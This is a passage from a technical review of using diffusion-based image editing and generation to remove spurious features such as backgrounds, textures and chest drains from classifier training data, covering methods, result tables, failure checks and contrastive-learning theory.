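| InstructPix2Pix | 66.8 | 62.3 | 70.3 | 27.7 | 56.8 |

Generating images from text alone helps most when the training images contain little detail. With DomainNet's doodles as the only training environment, ERM reached 6.9%, SDEdit 15.9% and text alone 48.4%. With Office-Home's photographs, text alone and SDEdit both reached 67%. An editor such as SDEdit keeps part of the source image, which is a disadvantage when the source is a doodle of a bicycle made of a few crooked lines.

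This comparison is weaker evidence about interventions than it seems, because pictures made from text alone amount to a second training set drawn from the generator. Much of the gain on doodles must come from what Stable Diffusion learned about 345 kinds of object. The tests with a known spurious feature are closer to what an intervention is for. For ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, the prompts combined objects and backgrounds at random. For CelebA, they paired hair colour and gender at random. For texture bias, they changed the object's material. Texture bias is the share of decisions that follow texture when texture and shape indicate different classes.

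| | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Background gap | Texture bias | Accuracy, hair–gender link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 12.5 | 72.5 | 77.2 |
| PixMix | 79.8 | 12.2 | 64.6 | 76.6 |
| SDEdit | 73.3 | 9.6 | 55.5 | 86.6 |
| Text alone | 69.6 | 6.2 | 51.2 | 90.0 |
| ControlNet | 75.2 | 10.5 | 62.6 | 89.3 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 78.9 | 9.3 | 53.6 | 86.9 |
| Retrieval | 73.8 | 6.3 | 51.9 | 77.9 |

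The hair-colour result is the most convincing because accuracy with the link reversed rose by up to 12.8 points, while accuracy on familiar pictures fell by less than one. Text alone halved the gap between accuracy on matching and random backgrounds, but only because accuracy fell more on matching backgrounds (from 86.0% to 75.8%) than on random ones (by almost four points). PixMix had the best accuracy on random backgrounds, although it barely changed the gap.

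Background edits seem to work better when they leave the object unchanged. SDEdit redraws the whole image, and Yuan and colleagues show examples in which dogs change breed and houses change structure. When they gave Stable Diffusion exact object outlines and let it repaint only the background (*inpainting*), accuracy on random backgrounds reached 80.6%, compared with 71.9% for ERM and 77.7% for SDEdit in the same experiment. The gap in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds fell to 6.5 points, with no loss on matching backgrounds. SDEdit's 77.7% is over four points higher than in the main comparison, so small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one is better.

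Stable Diffusion generates some kinds of images poorly. The differences between hospitals in Camelyon17 are hard to describe in words, so Yuan and colleagues had the model learn them from sample images, but the tissue it generated was unrealistic. It also distorted microscope images of cells. For field photographs of wheat, it generated plants of the wrong species, although its training data includes many images of wheat from other angles.

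### Retrieving real pictures instead

Retrieval's strong performance in these results raises the question of why one would generate a painting of an elephant if a search engine can find a real one. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They fine-tuned CLIP either on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 or on real pictures from LAION-2B, the two billion captioned pictures on which the generator was trained. By the data processing inequality, the generated pictures can't contain information about the world that LAION-2B lacks.

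Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five recognition tasks. The gap was largest for identifying aircraft models, where a classifier using CLIP's original features reached 64.9% accuracy. Training on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while training on the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took about 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

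To find out why, Geng and colleagues ran the retrieved pictures through SDEdit, which adds the generator's flaws while keeping the content, at increasing strengths. For aircraft, even the weakest pass reduced accuracy, so the flaws alone do harm. Wrong details also do harm, because pictures edited at a strength of 0.5, which still had correct engines and wheels, trained a better classifier than fully generated ones, in which an Airbus A320 often had the wrong number of engines. From 0.6 upwards, SDEdit damaged the engines and wheels. The 0.75 that Yuan and colleagues used is probably safe for elephants and guitars, but not for classes that differ in small parts. On ImageNet's broader classes, accuracy held up until about 0.5.

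Geng and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and left robustness for later, so their results support only limited conclusions about robustness. An intervention needs pictures that are rare in the source, such as waterbirds in forests, and a search can only return what somebody has photographed. Yuan and colleagues couldn't find a cup in the Amazon forest or a clock in the rain, though the search engine was imprecise and may have missed them. In their hair-colour test, retrieval was hardly better than ERM. They describe retrieval as weaker than most generative methods at removing spurious features, but their figures support that only for hair colour. On texture bias and the background gap, only generating images from text alone did better than retrieval. Geng and colleagues suggest generating compositions that are missing from the source collection.

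*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) generates pictures selectively instead of in bulk. Its classifiers beat ones trained on real ImageNet photographs by up to 15% on art and sketches, though real sketches found by search would be a stronger baseline. *SynGallery* (2026) tests recognition of individual paintings. Training on 12,403 synthetic views of the paintings hanging in a gallery gave a precision score of 73.5, against 67.2 for the same number of real studio photographs. The synthetic pictures probably did better because they varied the viewpoint and surroundings, which studio photographs keep fixed.

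### Changing the bird and keeping the background

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *DDB*, reverse the usual edit. Their method, Diffusion Driven Balancing, replaces the object, changes the label to match, and keeps the original background. A landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest. This breaks the correlation as well as a new background would, and nobody has to name the spurious feature, because everything outside the object stays as it was. It works in six steps:

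1. *Choose pictures.* An ERM model trains as usual, and the method takes the pictures in each class with the lowest loss, which mostly show the common pairing.
2. *Learn a word for each class.* "Waterbird" is a poor prompt, since the class covers dozens of species. *Textual inversion* invents a new word C and adjusts only the numbers that represent it, until the prompt "a photo of a C bird" helps the frozen generator remove noise from 20 to 40 example pictures. The loss is the same as in the diffusion model's own training.
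3. *Find the object.* LangSAM, a network that outlines whatever a text describes, receives the word "bird" and returns a mask M, equal to 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere.
4. *Repaint it.* The program adds noise only inside the mask and removes it under the other class's new word:

$$z_t = (1-M)\odot z_0 + M\odot\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon\big)$$

5. *Prune.* Two tests, described below, remove failed edits.
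6. *Retrain.* ERM continues on the original and new pictures, with adjustable weights on the new ones.

The examples for the second step come from the rare groups where possible, because a word learned from waterbirds on water might come to mean water as well as the bird. Using that word to edit a forest image would then add a puddle.

An edited picture x′ passes the pruning step if the ERM model gives the *old* class a lower probability than it gives that class's training pictures on average, and if the repainted region contributes enough to the *new* class y′. The method measures that contribution with *integrated gradients*, which add up the effect of each pixel k along a straight path from the original picture x to the edited one:

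$$\rho = \sum_k M_k\,(x'_k - x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{y'}\big(x+a(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,da$$

The model that filters the edited images is the same confounded model that the method is meant to repair. If it labels birds mainly by background, a perfect image of a waterbird in a forest may barely change its prediction, and pruning would discard one of the most useful images. The tests are lenient enough that this may rarely happen, but the risk is a reason to check the discarded images.

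The next table gives worst-group accuracy. DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced set of real images, and DaC cuts up existing images and recombines the parts.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6 | 42.2 | 67.0 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| DaC | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| DDB without pruning | 91.3 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| DDB | 93.0 | 85.8 | 81.2 |

DDB has a clear advantage only on MetaShift. On Waterbirds it matches DFR, which needs no generator. On CelebA it does worse than DFR, and its average accuracy is 87.3%, compared with 96.0% for ERM. DDB doesn't need group labels for the training set, but Yazdan Parast and colleagues used validation-set group labels to tune it.

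Pruning improves results by 0.6 to 4.1 points. On MetaShift, it removed 299 of the 400 edits that started from dogs, because many of the dogs were tiny or missing from the picture. CelebA had a similar problem, since LangSAM had no hair to outline when people were bald or wore hats.

Textual inversion has a larger and less regular effect. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% without it, and 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3% with 10, 20, 30 and 40 example pictures. The published figure is the 93.0% from 30 pictures, well above the other settings. Its reported margin of ±0.1 covers only repeated retraining, not new words or new edits, so rerunning the whole method could easily give a score closer to 90%. Yadav and colleagues report 88.4% for DDB on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift, presumably from their own runs.

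### Traces of the generator

Editing only the rare combinations creates a new spurious feature, the traces left by the generator. After pruning, DDB adds about 770 generated waterbirds on land to the 56 real ones, so over 90% of the waterbirds on land carry traces of Stable Diffusion. A network could learn that land with these traces means "waterbird" and land without them means "landbird", and would then misclassify real waterbirds on land. DDB's results on real test pictures show that its classifiers did not rely entirely on this shortcut, but the traces are easy to learn. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears with current generators and found that neural networks could easily tell the copies from the originals, even where people could not. It warns that validation on synthetic pictures would not reveal a classifier's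 poor performance on real ones.

The remedy is to edit the common combinations as well. Yadav and colleagues used FLUX.1-Fill, a newer inpainting model, to give every Waterbirds training picture four new backgrounds: an ocean, a lake, a mountain and a forest floor. Traces of the generator are therefore equally common for both kinds of bird on both kinds of background. After each edit, they paste the original bird back through a slightly shrunken, blurred mask, because the model's autoencoder also alters parts of the picture outside the area being edited.

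Even so, the edited pictures did not improve worst-group accuracy by themselves. Used as ordinary labelled images with group DRO, a method that puts more weight on whichever group has the highest loss, they gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%. The paper's main comparison lists group DRO without generated pictures at 91.6%. The full method, which uses contrastive training that treats the variants of one bird as a pair, reached 92.5%.

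### Newer generators and editors

Newer text-to-image models can produce worse training pictures than older ones. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures that 13 open models from 2022 to 2025 generated from class names alone. The newer the generator, the less accurate the classifier tended to be on real photographs of 200 ImageNet classes. Object detectors trained on the same pictures showed a similar decline. Their average precision, a score out of 100, was 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 with Qwen-Image, one of the newest models, compared with 20.2 with real training pictures. The newer models follow prompts more closely and draw more attractive pictures, but for a short prompt they draw nearly the same picture every time. Detailed captions, which a language model wrote from real photographs, recovered much of the loss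 in layout and content but hardly any in texture.

Part of the texture problem comes from the autoencoder. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues encoded and decoded real photographs with Flux's autoencoder, without otherwise changing them, a classifier trained on the results lost 2.4 points, and one limited to fine detail lost 13.9. Inpainting has the same problem unless the original object is restored afterwards, as Yadav and colleagues do.

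Editing avoids the lack of variety, since each result inherits the layout of a different photograph, and current editors need only an instruction. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image in this way, to change one object in a scene and see whether a vision-language model's answer changes. Quality is uneven, however:

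- *Edit3r* (2025) compares four editors. FLUX made the best-looking edits but sometimes put them in the wrong place. GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image found the right place but tended to alter other parts of the picture. InstructPix2Pix was the weakest.
- In *EditAgent* (2026), a general-purpose editor produced nothing usable for 256 of 600 requests, and drawing more samples didn't fix this. It was strongest on style and weakest on enhancement and geometry, where specialised tools usually won.
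- *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) describes invented textures, colour shifts and inconsistent backgrounds in output that looks sharper than the original.

A slight colour shift that is harmless in ordinary photo editing can become a new clue to the label in a training set, if edits towards one background cause it and edits towards another do not. These three papers evaluate the edited images themselves, and none trains a classifier on them to test whether it becomes more robust. *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification* (2026) does test this, using a method that varies the birds' surroundings without targeting the confounded pairing of bird type and background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 41.5% to 41.9%.

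Newer editors also take more time and money to run. Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs about 8 GB of graphics memory and half a second per picture on an A40, a data-centre graphics card, so Yuan and colleagues prepared all their PACS edits in about four hours. According to *EditJev* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit has 20 billion parameters and HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct has 80 billion. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used the paid Qwen-Image-3.0 service, where 4,396 of 5,079 attempts succeeded. The work took 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan, or 12 seconds per attempt and 0.15 yuan (roughly two US cents) per successful edit. At these rates, four new backgrounds for each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures would take under three hours with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one card, or about 74 hours and 2,800 yuan with the newer service, allowing for failed attempts. Inspecting the 19,000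 edits would be a bigger obstacle than paying for them.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on which feature is confounded and how fine the differences between the classes are.

| Situation | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded background, object easy to outline | Inpaint the background, then paste the object back | Bad masks, traces of the generator |
| Confounded background that is hard to name | Inpaint the object and change the label | Wrong species or breed, biased pruning |
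| Confounded style or texture, broad classes | Generate from text, with varied and detailed prompts | Too little variety |
| One attribute, such as hair colour | Generate from text, or edit with fixed edges | Other attributes change too |
| Classes that differ in small details | Retrieve real pictures | The rare combination may not exist |
| Tissue, cells and other specialist images | A hand-designed augmentation, such as stain changes | Needs expert knowledge |

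In most of these cases, retrieving existing images is worth trying before generating new ones, provided that the source collection is searchable. A full copy of Stable Diffusion's source collection takes over 200 terabytes, while the generator takes about 8 gigabytes. If a search for ducks in forests returns a few hundred correct pictures, they will have no traces of a generator and can be used to test whatever method comes next.

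Editing the whole picture with SDEdit suits changes of style when the training pictures already contain most of what the new style needs, so it works for photographs but not doodles. For fine-grained classes, the strength should stay at 0.5 or below, which may be too weak to remove the background. In that case, inpainting works better.

A trial of a few hundred pictures, spread evenly over all combinations of label and confounded feature, is worthwhile before a full run with any of the generative methods. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy on PACS rose by about 1.5 points as the number of generated pictures per original and style increased to six, then began to fall, so a larger run may not be needed.

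## Checking that an edit changed only what it was meant to change

A generator asked for a duck in a forest may draw a goose in a forest, a duck on a pond, or a duck in a forest with a puddle at its feet. Each of these pictures breaks a different condition for a valid intervention:

1. *Label preservation*: the original label is still correct. To measure this, mix edited pictures with untouched ones, ask people who haven't seen the labels to name the object, and compare how often they give the original label in each set. (People disagree about ordinary photographs too.)
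2. *Effectiveness*: the chosen feature has the requested value. The measure is the share of edited pictures in which a judge who hasn't seen the prompt names that value.
3. *Isolation*: nothing else that bears on the label changed along with it. The measure is how often other attributes, such as season or lighting, differ between the original and the edited picture, counted separately for each class and each requested background.

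Software can do part of the checking. In *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025), a vision-language model answers fixed questions about background, colour and texture, and the pipeline discards images that fail. The teacher in CFKD and the pruning step in Diffusion Driven Balancing do related jobs. To measure how well an edit leaves the rest of the image unchanged, *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, between each face and its edited version. LPIPS is an imprecise measure of this because it also counts the intended change and may barely register a small detail that gives away the label.

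Isolation is the hardest condition to check because someone has to think of what else might have changed. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of plates in the grass. The images matched the request, but an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. The main problem was that almost all the generated plates were empty, while ImageNet's usually have food on them. On plates that resembled ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it, but it was only 6% on empty plates.

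### What bad edits cost

Suppose an engineer edits 1,000 of the coast and forest pictures, half of them waterbirds, and chooses each new background by a coin flip. In 6% of the results the bird has turned into the other class, and 20% keep the old background whatever the prompt requested. The old backgrounds match the label 95% of the time and the new ones 50%, so the overall match is

$$0.2\times 0.95 + 0.8\times 0.5 = 0.59$$

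For two equally common classes and backgrounds, the correlation is twice the match minus one. It falls from 0.90 to 0.18, so the edits remove four fifths of it. The 60 lost birds make 6% of the labels wrong. Adding the 1,000 originals to the training set halves the label noise but brings back much of the correlation:

| Training pictures | Background matches label | Correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
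| Originals | 95% | 0.90 | 0% |
| Edits with these failures | 59% | 0.18 | 6% |
| Originals and flawless edits | 72.5% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Originals and edits with these failures | 77% | 0.54 | 3% |

Keeping the originals therefore does more to preserve the correlation than the failed edits do.

The 6% of edits that lost the bird are harmless only if they are spread evenly. About 205 of the edited pictures are waterbirds on land, the combination the engineer most wanted. If all 60 failures are in that group, 29% of it has the wrong label. The engineer should therefore count failures separately for each combination of label and background.

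An inspector who compares pictures with prompts will also miss about half of the 200 unchanged backgrounds, because in those cases the coin flip selected the background that was already there. Discarding the 100 visible failures therefore lowers the match from 59% to 55%, not to 50%. It is safer to make two versions of each photograph, one on water and one on land, and keep them only if both came out right.

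### Why confounded data make isolation difficult

In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that changing only the intended feature gets harder as the confounding gets stronger. If 95% of the red digits in a training set are sevens, a generator learns what "red" looks like almost entirely from sevens. If it then draws a seven whenever it is asked for red, its output still resembles 95% of the red examples, so training does little to correct the error.

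In their causal graph, hidden confounders influence the label and the other attributes, and these together produce the image. No attribute causes another, so setting one of them leaves the rest at their usual frequencies. Reddy and colleagues measure confounding by how far the observed frequencies depart from this, adding up both directions:

$$\text{confounding}(Z_i, Z_j) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(z_i,z_j)}{P(z_i)\,P(z_j)}\right]$$

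The expectation is the *mutual information* of the two attributes, which is zero when they are independent. Anyone with attribute labels can compute it from a table of counts, before and after adding edited pictures. The paper describes confounding as proportional to correlation, but in its own figures the two rise together without being proportional. When the correlation between colour and digit rises from 0.10 to 0.95, confounding rises from 0.07 to 4.04, which is 56 times as much.

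To stop a generator from changing two confounded attributes together, CONIC trains it on two sets of pictures that share one of them. For Waterbirds, it could learn to turn landbirds on water into landbirds on land. Both sets contain only landbirds, so they don't differ in the type of bird. The generator would then change the background of waterbirds from water to land. CONIC uses a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that learn to convert pictures from one set to the other and back without matched examples. Two pretrained networks compare each picture with its conversion. One penalises the generator if the attribute to be changed still looks the same, and the other if the attribute to be kept looks different.

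The digit tests use the three kinds of colouring from the CGN experiments, with 95% confounding. In the training data, digits 0 to 4 are also thin and digits 5 to 9 are thick. The table shows percent accuracy on digits without these correlations and, for CelebA, on blond men.

| | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.4 | 43.3 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| Conditional GAN | 41.9 | 30.7 | 17.5 | 71.0 |
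| CGN | 42.2 | 47.5 | 43.8 | 69.3 |
| IRM | 55.3 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 72.3 |
| CONIC | 65.6 | 92.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 |

Adding pictures from an ordinary conditional GAN made the classifier worse than one trained with ERM on all three digit sets, as the argument implies, and the GAN's pictures visibly failed to separate digit from colour. On CelebA, CONIC reached only 73.7% without the two comparison networks, so those networks account for about two thirds of its gain. The CelebA result is weaker evidence than the digit results because every test picture shows a blond man, so a classifier that always answered "blond" would score 100%.

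CONIC also needs some exceptions to learn from. Waterbirds has 184 landbirds on water, but with a perfect pairing there would be none.

A generator can break isolation even when someone has specified the causal graph correctly. Diffusion models usually strengthen the effect of a description c with a guidance weight ω:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\omega)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + \omega\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

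If the condition c lists a patient's sex, race and disease, raising the guidance weight ω to make a change in the disease visible also exaggerates the other two. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by giving separate weights to the attributes that should change and those that should stay the same. It also checks whether reversing an edit restores the original image, which is another useful test of whether the edit changed only its target.

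### Removing a disease and keeping the chest drain

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays that show a drain usually show a pneumothorax too. In CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays, only 1% of the images have a drain and no pneumothorax. A classifier that has learned to detect drains could miss pneumothoraces in untreated patients.

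For *RadEdit* (2023), Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues wanted to test classifiers on X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. When they removed the pneumothorax with LANCE, an editing method guided only by the prompt, the drain disappeared too. In X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the same kind of edit erased the markers that distinguish left from right. Like the metal tokens in the pneumonia X-rays, these markers can reveal which hospital took the X-ray.

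RadEdit uses two masks. The edit mask covers the disease, and the keep mask covers whatever must stay, such as the drain. At each step of removing noise, the program applies the prompt only inside the edit mask, with a guidance weight w of 15:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\varnothing + m_{\text{edit}}\odot w\,(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here ε_c is the predicted noise with the prompt and ε_∅ without it. The program then restores the keep area from x̂, a copy of the original with the matching amount of noise:

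$$x^{\text{new}}_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + m_{\text{keep}}\odot(\hat x_{t-1} - x_{t-1})$$

The rest of the picture can adjust slightly, which avoids a visible seam. DiffEdit, an older method that changes nothing outside a single mask, left a dark border when it added disease to a lung. DiffEdit also finds its mask automatically, and the mask often included the chest drain.

About 630 X-rays edited to show a drain but no pneumothorax passed a quality filter, whereas the real test set had only 16 such images. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX fell from 93.3% accuracy on ordinary test images to 17.9% on the edited ones. To check whether the edits had failed to remove the disease, Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second classifier, trained on other data to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so bad edits can explain at most a small part of the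 first classifier's drop. Any test of a model on edited images should include such a control.

Another test measured isolation directly by adding fluid to images of healthy lungs and checking whether a network still found the lungs' original outlines. The overlap score was 95.5 out of 100 before editing, 93.9 after RadEdit and 80.1 after the better of two versions of LANCE.

Masks work only when the two features occupy different parts of the picture. A mask could keep a drain unchanged, but it couldn't preserve the size of a follicle while an edit changes its cells. Someone also has to know about the correlated feature and outline it. Even then, Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out unwanted changes.

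### Discarding pictures with low similarity scores

CLIP can score how well a picture matches a caption, so a simple check is to discard edits with low scores. Yuan and colleagues compared each edited picture with one caption for its class and one for its new environment, ranked the pictures on both, and averaged the ranks. They discarded the worst 10%, 25% or 50% before training. None of these cutoffs consistently improved accuracy, although the lowest-ranked pictures did include failed edits. Of the eight lowest-ranked "cartoon dogs", five looked like photographs of dogs and the other three were cartoons of something else.

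In earlier work, *Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2022), removing pictures that CLIP classified with low confidence raised accuracy from 44.1% to 44.6% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and from 53.3% to 54.8% on satellite images. Vendrow and colleagues found that people recognised both the object and the requested change more often after filtering, but this measures the quality of the pictures, not what a classifier learns from them.

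Yuan and colleagues suggest two explanations: newer generators make fewer mistakes, and the tasks differ. The second seems at least as important. In the earlier work, He and colleagues trained only on generated pictures, using elaborate prompts that sometimes introduced other objects, so there was more noise to remove and no real pictures to dilute it. They also trained only a final layer on CLIP's features, so the filter removed exactly the pictures that those features represented badly. Yuan and colleagues trained on the originals as well as the edits. In the worked example with originals included, even a perfect filter would lower the match between background and label only from 77% to about 76%, because it discards failed edits without replacing them.

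Filtering can also discard useful pictures. CLIP was trained on captioned web images, where ducks are mostly on water, so it may give a duck in a forest a lower score for "duck". In Vendrow and colleagues' set, 93% of pictures generated without a specified setting passed the filters, compared with 67% of those in a forest, though the forest pictures had to pass an additional test and more of them may have been bad. If a filter removes more waterbirds than landbirds from the forest pictures, it restores part of the correlation between bird and background. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) also scores each picture by its similarity to the average real image of its group, which favours typical pictures even more. After any filtering, an engineer should count the pictures left in each combination of class and setting and rebalance them.

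Similarity scores are also poor at detecting edits that changed more than they were meant to. The filter in RadEdit checks whether the picture changed in the direction implied by the change in caption, but Pérez-García and colleagues say it can't detect the artefacts made by LANCE and DiffEdit. Geng and colleagues kept only the 30% of pictures in each class that best matched the class name, but their generated airliners still often had the wrong number of engines.

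### Edit artefacts that predict the label

Some failures are visible, such as hard borders around the object, or contrast that changes for one requested background but not the other. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows faces that an older method edited from young to old. Some of the women have dark patches on their chins, because older men in the data are more likely to have beards.

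Classifiers can easily detect other traces that people cannot see, even in images that score well on a standard measure of realism, as *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) also found. These traces are most harmful when someone edits only the rare combinations, as DDB does.

Editing every combination equally does not fully solve this. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that no set of added synthetic pictures can make the label independent of background and source (real or synthetic) taken together, because adding pictures doesn't change the real ones. In the coast and forest data, water still means "waterbird" in 95% of the pictures without traces. A classifier could learn to ignore the background when it detects traces and to use it otherwise. Photographs from a new place have no traces, so the classifier would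 still rely on the background when labeling them.

Qraitem and colleagues train on balanced synthetic images first and real ones afterwards, rather than mixing the two. On a face dataset with a 95% pairing of age and gender, this beat mixing by over 10%. The second stage can bring the original bias back, so they combine that stage with other methods of reducing bias.

A simple test can detect leftover clues before the main model is trained. It covers the object in every edited picture with a box of fixed size and position, then trains a small network to predict the label from what remains. If no clues remain and the two classes are equally common, the network should score about 50% on held-out edits. In the worked example, it could reach 59% from the unchanged backgrounds alone, and a higher score would point to further clues, such as a colour shift. The box hides any changes to the bird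 itself, so a low score doesn't prove that the edit changed only what it was meant to.

After training, the engineer can run real test photographs through the editor, requesting the background each one already has. This adds the editor's traces and should change little else. If accuracy on waterbirds in forests is higher than on the original photographs, the classifier has probably learned that a forest with traces means "waterbird".

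## Training a representation on the intervened images

There are four main ways to train on edits that pass these checks. Most methods so far, including GenInt, add them to the training set as extra labelled images. The other three ways are to treat two versions of one object as a pair, give more weight to the combinations of label and background where the network does worst, and train several networks to disagree.

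| Use of the edits | What lowers the loss | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra labelled pictures | The right label for each picture separately | Class |
| Pairs | Similar representations for two versions of one object | None until the classifier is trained |
| Reweighted groups | Better results on the worst combination | Class and background |
| Ensemble | Different answers on generated pictures | Class, for the real pictures only |

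A network's *representation* of a picture is the list of numbers from which its last layer predicts the label. Adding labelled pictures makes the background less useful for predicting the label, but the representation may still encode the background. Later training on confounded photographs can then make the network rely on it again. Training on pairs of images changes the representation directly.

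### Pairs and the contrastive loss

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to give the two pictures in a pair similar representations and to give all other pictures different ones. SimCLR makes each pair by cropping and recolouring one picture twice, so both versions of a duck on a lake usually show the lake. Generated edits can give the two versions different backgrounds.

For a batch of B pairs, let z_m be the representation of picture m and p(m) its partner. The loss is

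$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2B}\sum_{m=1}^{2B} -\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_m, z_{p(m)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n\neq m}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_m,z_n)/\tau\big)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity (1 for lists that point the same way) and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences.

Suppose a batch contains four images: a duck on a lake, the same duck in a forest, a sparrow on a lake and a sparrow in a forest. A network that relies on the background might assign the duck on the lake a similarity of 0.9 to the sparrow on the lake and 0.1 to the other two images. With τ = 0.2, the loss for the duck on the lake is then about 4.0. If the network relies on the bird instead, and assigns a similarity of 0.9 to the duck in the forest and 0.1 to both sparrows, its loss is about 0.04.

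### When pairs recover the content

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove when this kind of training works. They assume that a process f turns content c and style s into a picture, and that the second version keeps the content and changes the style:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$$

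The network g then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls the outputs for the two versions together. The entropy H is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the available range, so a network can't succeed by giving every picture the same output. With many other pictures in the batch, the contrastive loss approximates this formula.

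The theorem concludes that g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The representation keeps everything about the content and takes nothing from the style. It requires that:

- f is smooth and invertible, so that a picture fully determines its content and style;
- the content is exactly the same in both versions;
- every style variable changes in at least some pairs, and can then take any value close to its old one;
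- practically every combination of content and style has some chance of occurring;
- the representation has as many dimensions as the content, the data are unlimited, and training finds the best possible solution.

The proof first shows that a function of the content alone can reach the lowest possible loss, since it gives both versions the same output and can spread its outputs evenly. Any other function that reaches the lowest loss must therefore also minimize both terms. If its output depended on style anywhere, some pairs would get two different outputs and the first term would be above zero. Finally, a smooth function that spreads its outputs evenly can't give different contents the same output, so h is invertible.

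The theorem allows content and style to be correlated, and even allows content to cause style, so it is relevant to confounded features. Its fourth condition would be violated if each type of bird always appeared against the same background. Editing each image twice, with independently chosen backgrounds, would restore the missing combinations of bird and background.

In a simulation with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in each they could predict from the representation. The share was at least 0.98 for content. For style, it was 0.07 when style was independent of content and 0.80 when content caused style, presumably because content then predicts style by itself. Similarly, in the coast and forest pictures, one could predict the background correctly 95% of the time from a representation that held only the type of bird. Checking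 whether a representation describes the background therefore requires test pictures in which bird and background are independent.

### A style feature that never varies

The theorem defines content as whatever stays the same in every pair. A spurious feature that the edits never change therefore counts as content, and under the theorem's conditions the representation keeps it.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed this with computer-rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, for which they knew every position, rotation and colour. They varied how the two versions in a pair differed, then tried to predict the object's class and the background's hue from the representation. A perfect score is 1, and guessing the class at random scores about 0.14.

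| How the two versions differ | Object class | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Small random crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large random crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| New positions, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| New positions and hues, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.02 |

When the experimenters only cropped the images, the representation kept the background's hue perfectly and lost most or all of the information about the class. The hue was probably enough to tell the images apart, so training did little to make the network learn shapes. When the experimenters rendered the scene again with new positions, the representation kept both the class and the hue. A spurious feature that the interventions don't vary can therefore remain fully in the representation, and can even displace the object, which they don't vary either.

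In the coast and forest example, suppose an engineer repaints the backgrounds but leaves the bluer coastal light on the birds. Both versions of each bird share that light, so contrastive training does not push the network to discard it, no matter how many backgrounds the engineer repaints.

The opposite mistake, changing a feature that the network should use, is also harmful. If an editor often alters a duck's bill, the bill differs within pairs and the network learns to ignore it. In ordinary labelled training, a few damaged bills only add noise. Pairing images of an elephant in a savanna and in a rainforest would likewise remove habitat from the representation, even where habitat is useful.

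### Four backgrounds for every object

The cross-variant method from Yadav and colleagues applies contrastive learning to edited backgrounds:

1. Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects from a text description, draws a box around the object. Another network, Segment Anything, turns the box into an outline. The program skips pictures in which it finds no object.
2. FLUX.1-Fill repaints the background four times, as described earlier, and the program discards an edit if Grounding DINO can no longer find the object.
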